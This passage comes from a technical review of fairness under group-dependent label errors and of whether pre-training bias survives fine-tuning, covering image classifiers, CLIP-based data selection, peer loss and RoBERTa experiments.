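Training on the men's masks alone, a simpler remedy, left a gap of 1.3 points in the smaller run, compared with 6.4 for the style-based method and 10.7 with no correction. This probably works because men's and women's faces need similar outlines, so it would be riskier for a disease that looks different in the excluded group. Both remedies depend on one group having mostly good labels. With 65% of the men's masks and 85% of the women's altered, the style-based method reduced the gap only from 8.9 points to 7.0, and confident learning found no difference between the groups.

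### Fairness methods trained or tested on wrong labels

Brown and Dai's 2020 framework allows the true base rate and the rate of wrong labels to change in each of two groups between training and a later audit. In one scenario the auditor has only new inputs, and in the other the auditor also has new labels, which may be wrong.

They tested an ordinary classifier and several fairness methods on synthetic data and census records. Most combinations of method and fairness measure held up well against both wrong labels and changed base rates. The exceptions depended more on the kind of error than on its amount. With the calibrated equalized odds method, it mattered whether errors affected only the disadvantaged group's positives or also the advantaged group's negatives. With the reweighing method, a classifier that was fair on the true labels could look unfair when the test labels contained both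 kinds of error.

An example shows why the second kind of error can distort an audit so much. Suppose each group has 400 people, 120 of them truly positive, and an error rate of 25%. In the advantaged group, 70 of the 280 negatives are recorded as positive, which makes 190 recorded positives. A perfect model accepts only 120 of them, an apparent true positive rate of 63%. In the disadvantaged group, 90 of the 120 positives are recorded correctly and the model accepts them all, so its apparent rate is 100% and it seems to favour that group by 37 points. If only the disadvantaged group had errors, the apparent true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, and the false positive rates would differ by about ten points. This example does not explain why the problem showed up mainly with reweighing.

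Reweighing weights each combination of group and label so that positive labels become equally common in both groups. In the opening example, it raises group B's 30 recorded positives to the equivalent of 40 and lowers group A's 50 to 40. That partly offsets the missing positives, but it would do the same if group B's lower rate were real. Brown and Dai trained their models only on data with equal true base rates, an assumption they note is common in research on label bias.

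Sharma and colleagues compared nine fairness methods after changing up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, and tested them on unaltered data. Many became less accurate and less fair. Results changed little for reweighing, an adaptive version of it, and exponentiated gradient, which trains a randomised classifier under a fairness constraint. Plain logistic regression, with no fairness correction, was often fairer than several of the fairness methods. A method can be stable and still have a large fairness gap. Sharma and colleagues also proved a guarantee for reweighing, but it covers missing examples from a group, not wrong labels.

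### Choosing training examples with a zero-shot predictor

Another approach is to keep examples with doubtful labels out of training. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to judge which recorded labels to trust. The method builds on RHO-LOSS, an earlier selection rule that requires a clean holdout set (separate examples with reliable labels).

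RHO-LOSS compares two losses. The loss on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the recorded label, so a label the model expects has a low loss and a surprising one has a high loss. The rule computes

score = L_train − L_holdout,

where L_train is the loss of the model in training and L_holdout is the loss of a second model trained on the clean holdout set. It then trains on the examples with the highest scores. The score approximates how much an example would improve the model's predictions on the holdout data.

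Suppose the model in training gives the recorded label a probability of 0.3, so L_train is 1.20. If the holdout model gives the label a probability of 0.9, L_holdout is 0.11 and the score is 1.10. The label is probably right, and the model in training has not yet learned it. If the holdout model gives the label a probability of only 0.1, L_holdout is 2.30 and the score is −1.10. The label is probably wrong, and the rule skips the example. An example that both models predict well scores close to zero, because the model in training has little left to learn from it.

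Reliable labels are often expensive, so Zhang and colleagues replace the holdout model with a zero-shot predictor, following earlier work on data selection. The score becomes

L_train − α · L_proxy,

where L_proxy is the zero-shot predictor's loss and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gets. The predictor never trained on the task's labels, so it cannot have copied errors from them. Zhang and colleagues concede, however, that it may have inherited label bias from its own training data and may represent the current task badly. They try to correct for this with a further term.

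### Peer prediction

The term comes from peer prediction, a way to reward honest reports when nobody can check them against the truth. Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, adapted it to training with wrong labels. Their peer loss for example i is

L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − L(f(xⱼ), yₖ),

where f is the classifier being trained, and j and k are two other examples drawn at random. The second part pairs one example's input with an unrelated example's label. A classifier that always predicts the commonest label does equally well on real and random pairs, so it gains nothing.

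Let e₊ be the share of positives with a negative label, and e₋ the share of negatives with a positive label. Liu and Guo show that

expected peer loss on recorded labels = (1 − e₊ − e₋) × expected peer loss on true labels.

As long as the error rates e₊ and e₋ sum to less than 1, the classifier that minimises peer loss on the recorded labels also minimises it on the true labels, so training doesn't require knowing the rates. In group B, e₊ = 0.4 and e₋ = 0. The accurate model disagrees with 20% of the recorded labels and 50% of randomly paired ones, so with a loss of 1 per mistake, its peer loss is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. On the true labels its peer loss would be 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and multiplying this by 1 − e₊ − e₋ = 0.6 gives the same −0.3.

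This result requires the errors to be independent of the input once the true label is known. The copying model disagrees with none of the recorded labels and 42% of randomly paired ones, so its peer loss is −0.42, lower than the accurate model's. But a model can copy the records only if the inputs reveal which positives have the wrong label, and then the errors are not independent of the input. If doctors mostly miss mild disease, and mild disease looks different on the image, peer loss can be lower for a model that misses it too.

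Liu and Guo's guarantee also requires balanced classes. Minimising the peer loss minimises the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, but this may not minimise the overall error rate when the classes are unbalanced. For that case, they weight the random-pair term. When e₊ and e₋ are equal, the ideal weight is zero because ordinary training already works despite such errors.

Zhang and colleagues change the random pairs so that the input comes from one group and the label from the other. For a woman's image, the term L_peer is the zero-shot predictor's average loss on that image over the labels recorded for men. The corrected proxy loss is L_proxy − γ · L_peer, where γ sets the strength of the correction. Substituting it into the earlier rule gives

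score = L_train − α · (L_proxy − γ · L_peer).

The final rule in Zhang and colleagues' paper, however, is L_train + (1 − α) · L_proxy − γ · L_peer. Because α is at most 0.9 in their experiments, this formula gives a higher score to labels that the zero-shot predictor considers improbable, which is the opposite of the stated purpose. They report that their method selects fewer mislabelled examples than competing methods, so the sign may be a mistake in the paper rather than in the experiments.

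Either way, L_peer is the same whether an image's label is right or wrong, because it depends on the image and the other group's labels, not on the label recorded for that image. Suppose the zero-shot predictor gives a woman a 90% chance of being positive, and half the men have positive labels. L_peer is then 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.20, whether her own label is positive or negative. In Liu and Guo's method, the term affects how the classifier is trained. Here the zero-shot predictor stays frozen, so the term can only make some kinds of image more likely to be selected than others.

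The correction also assumes that both groups have the same true base rate. If one group really has more disease, the method treats some of that difference as bias. Zhang and colleagues allow different error rates in the two groups but, like Liu and Guo, assume that label errors do not depend on the image.

### Datasets and results

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of face photographs. In CelebA, the task was to detect heavy make-up and the groups were men and women. In LFW+a, the task was to predict a person's gender and the groups were people with and without wavy hair. They introduced "symmetrical" label bias of 20% or 40%, scored 320 images at a time and trained on the best 32. The full method also resamples each selected batch to make labels equally common in the two groups. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the demographic parity gap:

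| Dataset and label bias | CLIP alone | Random selection | RHO-LOSS | Zhang and colleagues, no resampling | Zhang and colleagues, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, 20% | 90.8 / 0.11 | 89.0 / 0.03 | 89.5 / 0.06 | 90.0 / 0.02 | 90.9 / 0.01 |
| LFW+a, 40% | 83.2 / 0.21 | 79.8 / 0.07 | 83.9 / 0.08 | 86.2 / 0.08 | 88.7 / 0.04 |
| CelebA, 20% | 62.2 / 0.60 | 82.0 / 0.29 | 80.5 / 0.22 | 85.5 / 0.21 | 86.5 / 0.21 |
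| CelebA, 40% | 61.6 / 0.61 | 81.0 / 0.31 | 79.7 / 0.28 | 84.5 / 0.21 | 85.2 / 0.20 |

Two other baselines, which favour examples with large gradients, mostly did worse than random selection. The full method had the highest accuracy in every setting. It also learned faster, reaching 80% accuracy on CelebA with 20% label bias in 42 passes through the data, compared with 57 for RHO-LOSS and 117 for random selection.

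The fairness results are harder to interpret. Heavy make-up is much more common among women than men, so even a perfect classifier would have a large demographic parity gap on CelebA, and a small gap does not show that the method has removed wrong labels. The gap in true positive rates is more informative. For the full method, it was 0.38 and 0.35 at the two bias levels, slightly larger than CLIP's 0.32 and 0.33 but smaller than RHO-LOSS's 0.44 and 0.42.

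If "symmetrical" means that errors were equally common in both directions, the experiment also barely tests the peer term, because Liu and Guo's ideal weight for it is then zero. The opening example, where all the errors go one way, would be a harder test.

The choice of zero-shot predictor made little difference. Another version of CLIP was right only 55% of the time on CelebA with 20% label bias, which is close to chance, yet using it for selection still produced a classifier with 86.4% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence of robustness, but it could equally mean that the predictor contributes little and the gains come from other parts of the rule. A run without the predictor would help to decide between these explanations, but they did not report one.

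### When the predictor and the labels share an error

The case for a zero-shot predictor is that its mistakes come from a different source than the mistakes in the task's labels. Suppose a woman has a disease, and the model in training gives either label a probability of 0.5, so L_train is 0.69. With α = 1 and no peer term, the scores are:

| Predictor's probability of disease | Score if the record is "disease" (right) | Score if the record is "healthy" (wrong) |
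|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 0.2 | −0.92 | 0.47 |

In the first row, the predictor detects the disease, and the rule favours the correct label. In the second row, it has learned to miss the disease in women, as the doctors did. The rule therefore keeps mislabelled records and discards correctly labelled ones, which makes the training data worse. The peer term adds the same amount to both scores in a row, so it cannot reverse their order.

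The pre-training labels and the task labels are likely to share errors when they come from similar people or procedures, such as radiology reports from hospitals that miss the same disease. Class skew can cause a similar failure even without shared errors, because a predictor that underestimates the probability of a rare disease will make correct diagnoses of it look like label errors.

Zhang and colleagues' own experiment also gives reason to doubt that the predictor is independent of the labels. On LFW+a, CLIP's demographic parity gap rose from 0.11 to 0.21 when the label bias rose from 20% to 40%. That gap depends only on the predictions and the groups, and a zero-shot predictor's predictions should not change when the task's labels do. Either the test images differed between the two settings, or the predictor was somehow fitted to the altered labels.

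### What a small independently labelled sample would add

A team can use a small sample with reliable labels to check whether the predictor shares the errors. Suppose the groups in the opening example were much larger but had the same proportions. The team could ask experts to re-examine 100 recorded negatives from each group without seeing the existing labels. It would expect about 29% of the group B sample to be wrong, with a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, and none of the group A sample. The team could then estimate group B's true base rate as 30% + 0.70 × 28.6% = 50%, which it could not do from the original records alone. Checking some recorded positives as well would detect errors in the other direction.

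The team could test the zero-shot predictor on the same 29 or so cases. If it also predicts "negative" for most of them, it shares the error and will not filter it out. If it predicts "positive" for most, and rarely contradicts records that the experts confirm, the team has reason to use it on the rest of the data. With so few cases, the estimated rate of agreement could have a standard error of about nine percentage points, but that is precise enough to distinguish a predictor that catches most of the errors from one that repeats them.

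Reliable labels can also help correct a model. In the smaller segmentation run, Parikh and colleagues took the network trained on partly shrunken masks and trained it further on correct ones. The gap fell from 10.7 points to 0.5, a better result than any method without correct masks achieved in that run. They report using 200 correctly labelled images in their results table but 1,000 in their text.

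The new labels must come from a source that does not share the original labels' errors. A second radiologist trained to the same standard may miss the same cases as the first, and the wrong labels would then appear correct. A biopsy or a later diagnosis would be a better check where one exists, although patients who have had a biopsy may differ from those who have not.

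## Image classifiers: does bias survive fine-tuning?

Parikh and colleagues removed most of their network's bias by training it further on correct masks, but those masks included women, the group whose labels had been wrong. A pre-trained model can also be biased about something that never appears in the downstream data. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple linear classifier to explain why fine-tuning may leave such a bias in place.

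### Why fine-tuning can leave a weight unchanged

The classifier multiplies each feature of an image x by a weight, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). After each training image with label y, which is 1 or 0, gradient descent changes the weights by

−η(p − y)x,

where η sets the step size. Since η(p − y) is a single number, every update is a multiple of the image itself. All the updates together are therefore a weighted sum of the target images. The set of all such sums is the span of the images. Any part of the weights at right angles to the span stays exactly as pre-training left it.

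Suppose one feature equals 1 if an image has a yellow square in the corner and 0 otherwise, and its weight in the source model is 2. No target image has the square, so every update to this weight is −η(p − y) × 0 = 0, and the weight is still 2 after a million images. Adding the square to an image with a score of 0 then raises the score to 2 and the predicted probability of the positive class from 50% to 1/(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 88%. A test set without squares would not reveal the problem.

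The result changes if half the target images in each class have the square. When an image has the square and its other features add up to zero, the model gives it an 88% probability of being positive, although only half of such images are. The average update from these images is −0.38η, so the weight falls until it reaches 0.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a general version for logistic regression. If the loss has a minimum and training continues until it gets there, then

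final weights = w* + the part of the initial weights at right angles to the span,

where w* depends only on the target data. If 80% of the target images with the square were positive, and the other images were evenly split, the weight would end at ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 whether it started at 2 or at 0. The target data can therefore correct an upstream bias, but they can also introduce one that pre-training does nothing to prevent.

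This account holds only loosely for deep networks. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights that training on the target images would otherwise leave unchanged. Deep networks also have several layers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses a model in which one layer, B, computes features and another, v, turns them into a score. Fine-tuning leaves the features Bu unchanged for an input direction u outside the span, but it changes v, so the effect of u on the score can grow or shrink.

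### Salman and colleagues' experiments

Salman and colleagues ran four sets of tests, mostly with ResNet-18, a small standard image network. In the first three, they pre-trained two models, one with the bias and one without, and adapted both to the same target data.

#### A yellow square on dog images

In one experiment, researchers added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog images without changing the labels. They trained one model on this altered dataset and a comparison model on the original. They then adapted both models to other datasets, including photographs of food, cars and flowers, none of which had the square in training. To measure the bias, they added the square to test images that a model had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong. They needed the comparison model because a square can also cause mistakes by covering part of the picture.

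Under fixed-feature transfer, the models pre-trained with the square were consistently more sensitive to it. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect without removing it. In a further test on CIFAR-10, the other architectures were less sensitive to the square than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning, so the main experiments may overstate how much bias remains. Putting the square on more of the dog images made the source model more sensitive, but the adapted model's sensitivity showed no clear trend.

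Salman and colleagues then balanced the target data by adding the square evenly across the classes. This removed the bias under full fine-tuning, but not completely under fixed-feature transfer. They had replaced the last layer, so its old weights cannot explain the remaining bias. The square probably activates some of the same features in the frozen layers as a dog does. If so, the new layer cannot ignore the square without losing information it needs for other images.

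#### People in pictures of dogs

The next test used COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. In the biased source data, people appeared with dogs but not with cats, while the comparison data contained no people. The target data were 485 images of cats and 485 of dogs, also without people. The model first trained on the biased data was still highly sensitive to the presence of people after both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning. Because the target data had no people, the test does not show whether balancing would have helped.

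#### Age and gender

For the third test, Salman and colleagues trained models to classify CelebA faces as young or old, using these numbers of photographs:

| Dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased source | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Balanced source | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Target: women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Target: 20% men | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
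| Target: 50% men | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

With all three target datasets, and under both kinds of adaptation, the model pre-trained on the biased source data relied more on gender than the model pre-trained on the balanced source data. The women-only result fits the linear argument, since the target data contain no evidence about men. The other two results do not fit, because gender and age are unrelated in those target datasets and full fine-tuning should therefore have removed the bias. One possible reason is that the network had not reached the end state the theorem describes after 20 passes through the data.

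#### Features that ImageNet models already use

The last test used biases that nobody had planted. A standard ImageNet model tends to predict "tennis ball" when an image contains a round yellow shape, and "chainlink fence" when it contains a chain-like pattern. Salman and colleagues overlaid these shapes on test images from CIFAR-10, which has neither class. The overlays shifted the predictions of models pre-trained on ImageNet heavily towards particular CIFAR-10 classes, under both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning, but hardly changed the predictions of models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues found the same pattern with several other target datasets, but did not try balancing the target data.

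This test is closer to ordinary practice than the yellow square test, but it gives weaker evidence about the cause because it has no second ImageNet model that lacks the bias. The comparison with a model trained from scratch shows that something in pre-training caused the shift, but not that the tennis ball images did.

#### What kind of bias these experiments tested

These biases were all spurious correlations, not the result of wrong labels. In a spurious correlation, a feature goes together with a label in the training data without being part of what the label means. Group-dependent label error can create the same kind of correlation. If annotators recorded many older women as "young", a model would learn to associate women with youth, much as one did from the photographs Salman and colleagues selected. Such an association might also survive fine-tuning, but they did not test that or class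 skew, such as CLIP's tendency to favour classes that are common on the web.

### Correcting the bias with fine-tuning data

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) agree that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but find that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data often correct it. They cite earlier work on language models that also found that fine-tuning data matters more than pre-training data. They used ResNet-50, a larger relative of Salman and colleagues' network, and always fine-tuned every layer.

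They first measured how often an upstream bias matters. They pre-trained one model to classify the gender of CelebA faces, so that its features would depend heavily on gender, and three control models to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,024 photographs to recognise 11 other attributes, and compared the false positive rates for women and men. The gender model had a larger gap than the most biased control for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven.

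The upstream model mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute. Its effect usually shrank as the fine-tuning data grew. The gender and control models reached similar gaps with about 512 fine-tuning images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. But when Wang and Russakovsky used a version of COCO in which the objects were closely tied to gender, increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the difference between the models.

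They then tried to correct the bias. Women made up only 20% of the people with eye bags in the test data. They left the test data unchanged and raised the women's share in the fine-tuning data, either by choosing different photographs or by reweighting the existing ones. They did the same for recognising chairs in COCO. The table gives the results for two pre-trained models, MoCo for eye bags and Places for chairs. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. A negative gap means more false positives for men.

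| Task and method | Women among positives in fine-tuning data | AUC | False positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye bags, different photographs | 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| | 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| | 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Eye bags, different weights | 20% | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| | 30% | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| | 40% | 0.86 | −0.17 |
| Chairs, different photographs | 20% | 0.84 | −0.024 |
| | 40% | 0.84 | −0.002 |

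Fine-tuning on different photographs reduced the gap for eye bags by 41 percentage points and lowered AUC by 0.03. Training from scratch also avoids upstream bias, but it was much less accurate with small datasets. Adjusting the fine-tuning data therefore kept most of the benefit of pre-training.

However, not all of the original gap of 0.46 was inherited. The unadjusted fine-tuning data also linked eye bags with men, so a model could have learned the association there. The experiment shows that the fine-tuning data can control the total gap, but not how much of the inherited part they overwrote, which a team that only wants a fairer model may not need to know.

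#### Groups missing from the pre-training data

Wang and Russakovsky also studied underrepresentation. They divided a category into two kinds, such as light hair into blond and brown, and pre-trained one model on each kind. After fine-tuning on 128 images split equally between the two kinds, the model pre-trained without a given kind had an AUC 0.124 lower on that kind than the model pre-trained on it. With 1,024 images, the difference was 0.036.

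The next experiment started with fine-tuning data in which only 10% of the positive images showed the kind missing from pre-training. Raising this share to 30% made up for the gap in six of 12 pairs with 128 images, and in eight of 12 with 1,024.

A more realistic test used Dollar Street, a collection of images of household objects from many countries. With 128 fine-tuning images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a model pre-trained on ImageNet had the right object among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time. A model pre-trained on GeoDE, a geographically diverse dataset, did so 13.1% of the time. When 20% of the fine-tuning images came from Dollar Street, the ImageNet model reached 21.7%. About 13 more Dollar Street images improved accuracy more than switching to the GeoDE model did. Pre-training may still matter, since the GeoDE model might also have improved with those images.

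### How both results can hold

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. This explanation fits the balanced yellow-square test, where only full fine-tuning removed the bias, but not the tests with people and dogs, faces, or tennis balls, where some bias survived even full fine-tuning.

Most of the results are better explained by whether the suspected feature varied in the fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky's images showed both men and women, with and without each attribute, so fine-tuning could correct the model's reliance on gender. In most of Salman and colleagues' tests, the target data lacked the suspected feature (squares, people or fences, depending on the test), so fine-tuning had no examples that could correct the model's reliance on it.

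The two groups' results for CelebA are harder to reconcile, because Salman and colleagues' balanced target data did include men. But the two teams studied different labels. Wang and Russakovsky excluded "young" because youth looks different in men and women. They also found that bias transfers more readily when gender is easier to learn than the attribute, and gender may well be easier to learn than age. Salman and colleagues also used the same task upstream and downstream, so the biased rule was useful from the first step of fine-tuning. They tested whether any difference remained between the two source models, while Wang and Russakovsky tested whether the final gap could be made small, and a small gap could still differ between source models.

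Leaving a group out of the target data can be harmless if the pre-trained model already treats that group well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. Given its overall accuracy, CLIP fine-tuned on the whole dataset did little better on its worst group than models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning on just 64 images of women, made up of photographs and copies edited to show the other hair colour, produced an accurate and much more robust model. Because this model saw no men in fine-tuning, its ability to handle them must have come largely from pre-training. In Salman and colleagues' women-only test, by contrast, what the model had learned about men in pre-training was biased, and that bias persisted through fine-tuning.

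### Retraining only the last layer

Fixed-feature transfer can reduce bias even though the pre-trained layers stay frozen, so a suspect source model does not always rule it out. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet model on suitable data made it rely less on the background, with little loss of accuracy on the original images. This can work if the frozen features represent the object and the background separately, because the last layer can then use the object and ignore the background. It may also take a lot of data. Wang and Russakovsky note that the comparable CelebA experiment used about 130,000 images, while theirs used 128 or 1,024.

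Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, describe last-layer methods as often very effective but sometimes insufficient. They also find that an ordinary last layer relies on the wrong features partly because standard training favours small weights. Suppose the object feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the background feature has a standard deviation of 5. To change the score by one point when a feature changes by one standard deviation, the classifier needs a weight of 1 on the object but only 0.2 on the background. A penalty on squared weights is then 1 for the object and 0.04 for the background, so training with this penalty favours the background.

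The proposed remedy, whitening, rescales the features and removes the correlations between them before the last layer is trained. Every direction then has the same variance, so the last layer no longer favors directions with higher variance. Whitening improved robustness on simulated data and standard benchmarks, and it does not require knowing which feature is spurious.

### CLIP models connected to a language model

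*From Global to Local* looked for bias transfer among real pre-trained models instead of planting a bias. The study took ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias, and connected each to the same language model to answer questions about images and write captions. It compared biases before and after adaptation, using several measures covering gender, skin tone and ethnicity. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

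The study's explanation is that training made the CLIP models' features more alike, because each model had to produce features that the same language model could use. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 to 0.994, and its standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003. If the adapted models are nearly the same, the remaining differences in their bias may be mostly due to chance.

Convergence is a plausible explanation, but the correlations are weak evidence that bias does not transfer. With only ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The upstream measurements also varied with the images used. Among 29 CLIP models, one had the fourth-lowest gender bias overall but the highest on pictures with guitars. A single score for each model may therefore be a poor measure of its bias on the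 images in a particular task.

The form of adaptation also matters, because CLIP and the language model both stayed frozen and training changed only a small two-layer network between them. That network learned from a large dataset, which included 558,000 captioned images. This setup differs from both full fine-tuning and ordinary fixed-feature transfer. The similarity scores also describe the features as a whole, so two models could match on almost all features and still differ on a rare one like the yellow square.

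### Pre-trained and from-scratch models on seven datasets

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) used seven datasets to compare models pre-trained on ImageNet with models trained from scratch. Four datasets contain photographs of people, two contain images of skin conditions, and one, Waterbirds, shows birds against land or water backgrounds. They tried the same range of training settings for both kinds of model. Pre-training generally raised overall performance, especially on the smaller datasets, but it did not consistently narrow the gap between groups. It did not harm the worst-performing group and often helped it.

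Pre-training on ImageNet therefore usually helped in these tasks, even where it left the gap unchanged. But the comparison used ordinary test images, and a model that reacts to yellow squares would look normal on images without them. Tan and colleagues also did not vary the bias in the pre-training data, so a harmful association could have transferred while better features offset its effect.

Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that methods that work on spurious correlations may not reduce gaps between demographic groups. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy from 85.6% to 89.8% and cut the gap between backgrounds from 2.9 to 1.5 percentage points. Across the six datasets with demographic groups, it narrowed the gap only on CelebA, by 0.02 points. Tan and colleagues warn that a link between birds and backgrounds may be easier to break than real differences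 in performance between groups of people. A demographic gap can also come from poor images, scarce data or wrong labels, which balancing does not fix.

### Finding out whether pre-training caused the bias

An internal feature can survive fine-tuning without affecting a model's answers. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examines an image model pre-trained on ImageNet. The model's attention heads select which parts of an image to draw information from. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head focused on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text. After full fine-tuning, it still did so in 121 of those 123.

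Muhumuza and Kalenzi also switched off the same head in a separate model already fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays. Its diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the affected X-rays and 5.2% of the others. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. Another possible explanation is that the text has little influence on the diagnosis. When they digitally erased the text, they measured where the head directed its attention, but not whether the diagnosis changed, which would have helped decide between the two explanations.

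Salman and colleagues' experiments combine that kind of test with a comparison model. A team adapts the pre-trained model, trains another from scratch on the same task data, and gives both models pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding a yellow square changes the pre-trained model's answer on 240 of 1,000 images and the other model's answer on 60. The square probably causes some mistakes by covering part of the picture, but the extra 180 changes suggest an effect of pre-training. If both models change their answers on about 240 images, the downstream data or the edit itself is the more likely cause. Repeating the test with a grey square of the same size would help to distinguish between these two causes.

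Some features, such as gender, are harder to isolate than a square overlaid on a photograph, because photographs of different men and women also differ in age, clothing and lighting. Cohen-Wang and colleagues edited hair colour, which comes closer to a clean comparison if the editing changes nothing else.

A model trained from scratch may be much less accurate when task data are scarce, and less accurate models make different mistakes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by training many models from scratch and plotting their accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary data. They then check whether a pre-trained model lies above or below the resulting line. A second pre-trained model without the suspected bias, if one exists, is an even better comparison because both models benefit from pre-training.

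## Language models: fine-tuning compared with prompting

The bias transfer hypothesis is that stereotypes a language model learns in pre-training cause harm in the tasks people adapt it for. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), using RoBERTa, a model with 125 million weights that learns by filling in missing words. They altered the pre-trained model in several ways and fine-tuned each version on the same data, much as Salman and colleagues did with image classifiers.

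The hypothesis concerns stereotyped associations, such as a link between surgeons and men, not wrong labels or class skew. Steed and colleagues measured bias before and after fine-tuning in two tasks:

| | Occupations | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Over 400,000 online biographies from 28 occupations | Just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages |
| Groups compared | Biographies written with she/her or he/him | Comments that mention one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" |
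| Bias before fine-tuning | How strongly the model prefers "she" to "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse" | How negative the model's suggestions are for the last word of sentences such as "gay people are ..." |
| Bias after fine-tuning | True positive rate for she/her biographies, divided by the rate for he/him | False positive rate for comments with the term, divided by the rate for all comments |

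In the toxicity task, a false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier flags as toxic. The paper's formula instead counts toxic comments that the classifier misses, which contradicts the text and is probably a misprint. In the occupation task, the biographies had their pronouns removed, so the classifier could infer gender only from other words.

### Changing the model before fine-tuning

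Steed and colleagues tried three changes to RoBERTa. They replaced all its weights with random ones, which amounts to skipping pre-training. They added random noise to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. They also applied SentDebias, an algorithm that looks for the directions v₁, v₂, ... in which the embeddings carry a bias and subtracts them from each embedding h:

ĥ = h − γ Σⱼ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ,

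where ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ measures how far h extends in the direction vⱼ. With the standard setting, γ = 1, the new embedding doesn't extend in those directions at all. Steed and colleagues went as far as γ = 50, which reverses the bias component and greatly enlarges it.

Removing pre-training or applying SentDebias made little difference to the occupation classifier's bias. Without pre-training, the pattern of upstream bias across the 28 occupations was almost uncorrelated with the original pattern (−0.08), but the patterns after fine-tuning were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.93). Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%. With SentDebias at γ = 50, the correlation after fine-tuning was 0.96. The classifier still recognised surgeons with he/him biographies 1.3 times as often as those with she/her biographies.

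In the toxicity task, skipping pre-training reduced the typical bias slightly, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay", did not shrink. This comparison is less informative because accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4%, and such a poor classifier makes many mistakes for other reasons.

Upstream and downstream bias were still correlated in the unaltered model, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause: web text and online biographies come from the same culture, so both link surgeons with men. They tested this with a regression:

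log(true positive ratio) = β₀ + β₁ · (upstream bias) + β₂ · (share of she/her biographies) + adjustments for the test sentence and the version of the model.

An occupation with ten percentage points more she/her biographies in the fine-tuning data had a 6.5% higher true positive ratio, for example 0.85 instead of 0.80. Weakening the upstream link between nurses and "she" as much as SentDebias did was associated with a change of only 0.5%, in the opposite direction from the one hypothesized. In the unaltered model, upstream bias alone explained about 3% of the variation in the ratio. Adding the share of she/her biographies raised this to 50%.

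These figures are less precise than they look, because the 140 observations in the regression for the unaltered model are 28 occupations, each repeated for five test sentences with the same downstream ratio. Upstream bias mattered more in the toxicity task, where a typical increase in negative associations went with a 3.7% higher false positive rate. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of a term's mentions that annotators had labelled toxic went with a 6.3% higher rate.

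That share can also include group-dependent label error if annotators too readily marked harmless comments about gay people as toxic. The regression cannot separate wrong labels from a real difference in how often people use a term abusively. Steed and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' prejudices could distort the study's measurements.

### Rebalancing the fine-tuning data

Balancing the fine-tuning data by pronoun can leave the bias pattern almost unchanged, even if those data explain most of the bias. Steed and colleagues discarded biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation had equal numbers of each pronoun. The resulting bias pattern had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. They point out that resampling changes the share of women among surgeons but not how their biographies describe them. For example, if female surgeons' biographies mention teaching more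 often than men's do, a classifier can still mistake these women for professors.

For toxicity, they removed comments that mention the identity terms, and did so with and without pre-training. The table shows how closely the bias pattern in each case matched that of the ordinary fine-tuned model:

| | Mentions kept | All mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1 (the model itself) | 0.93 |
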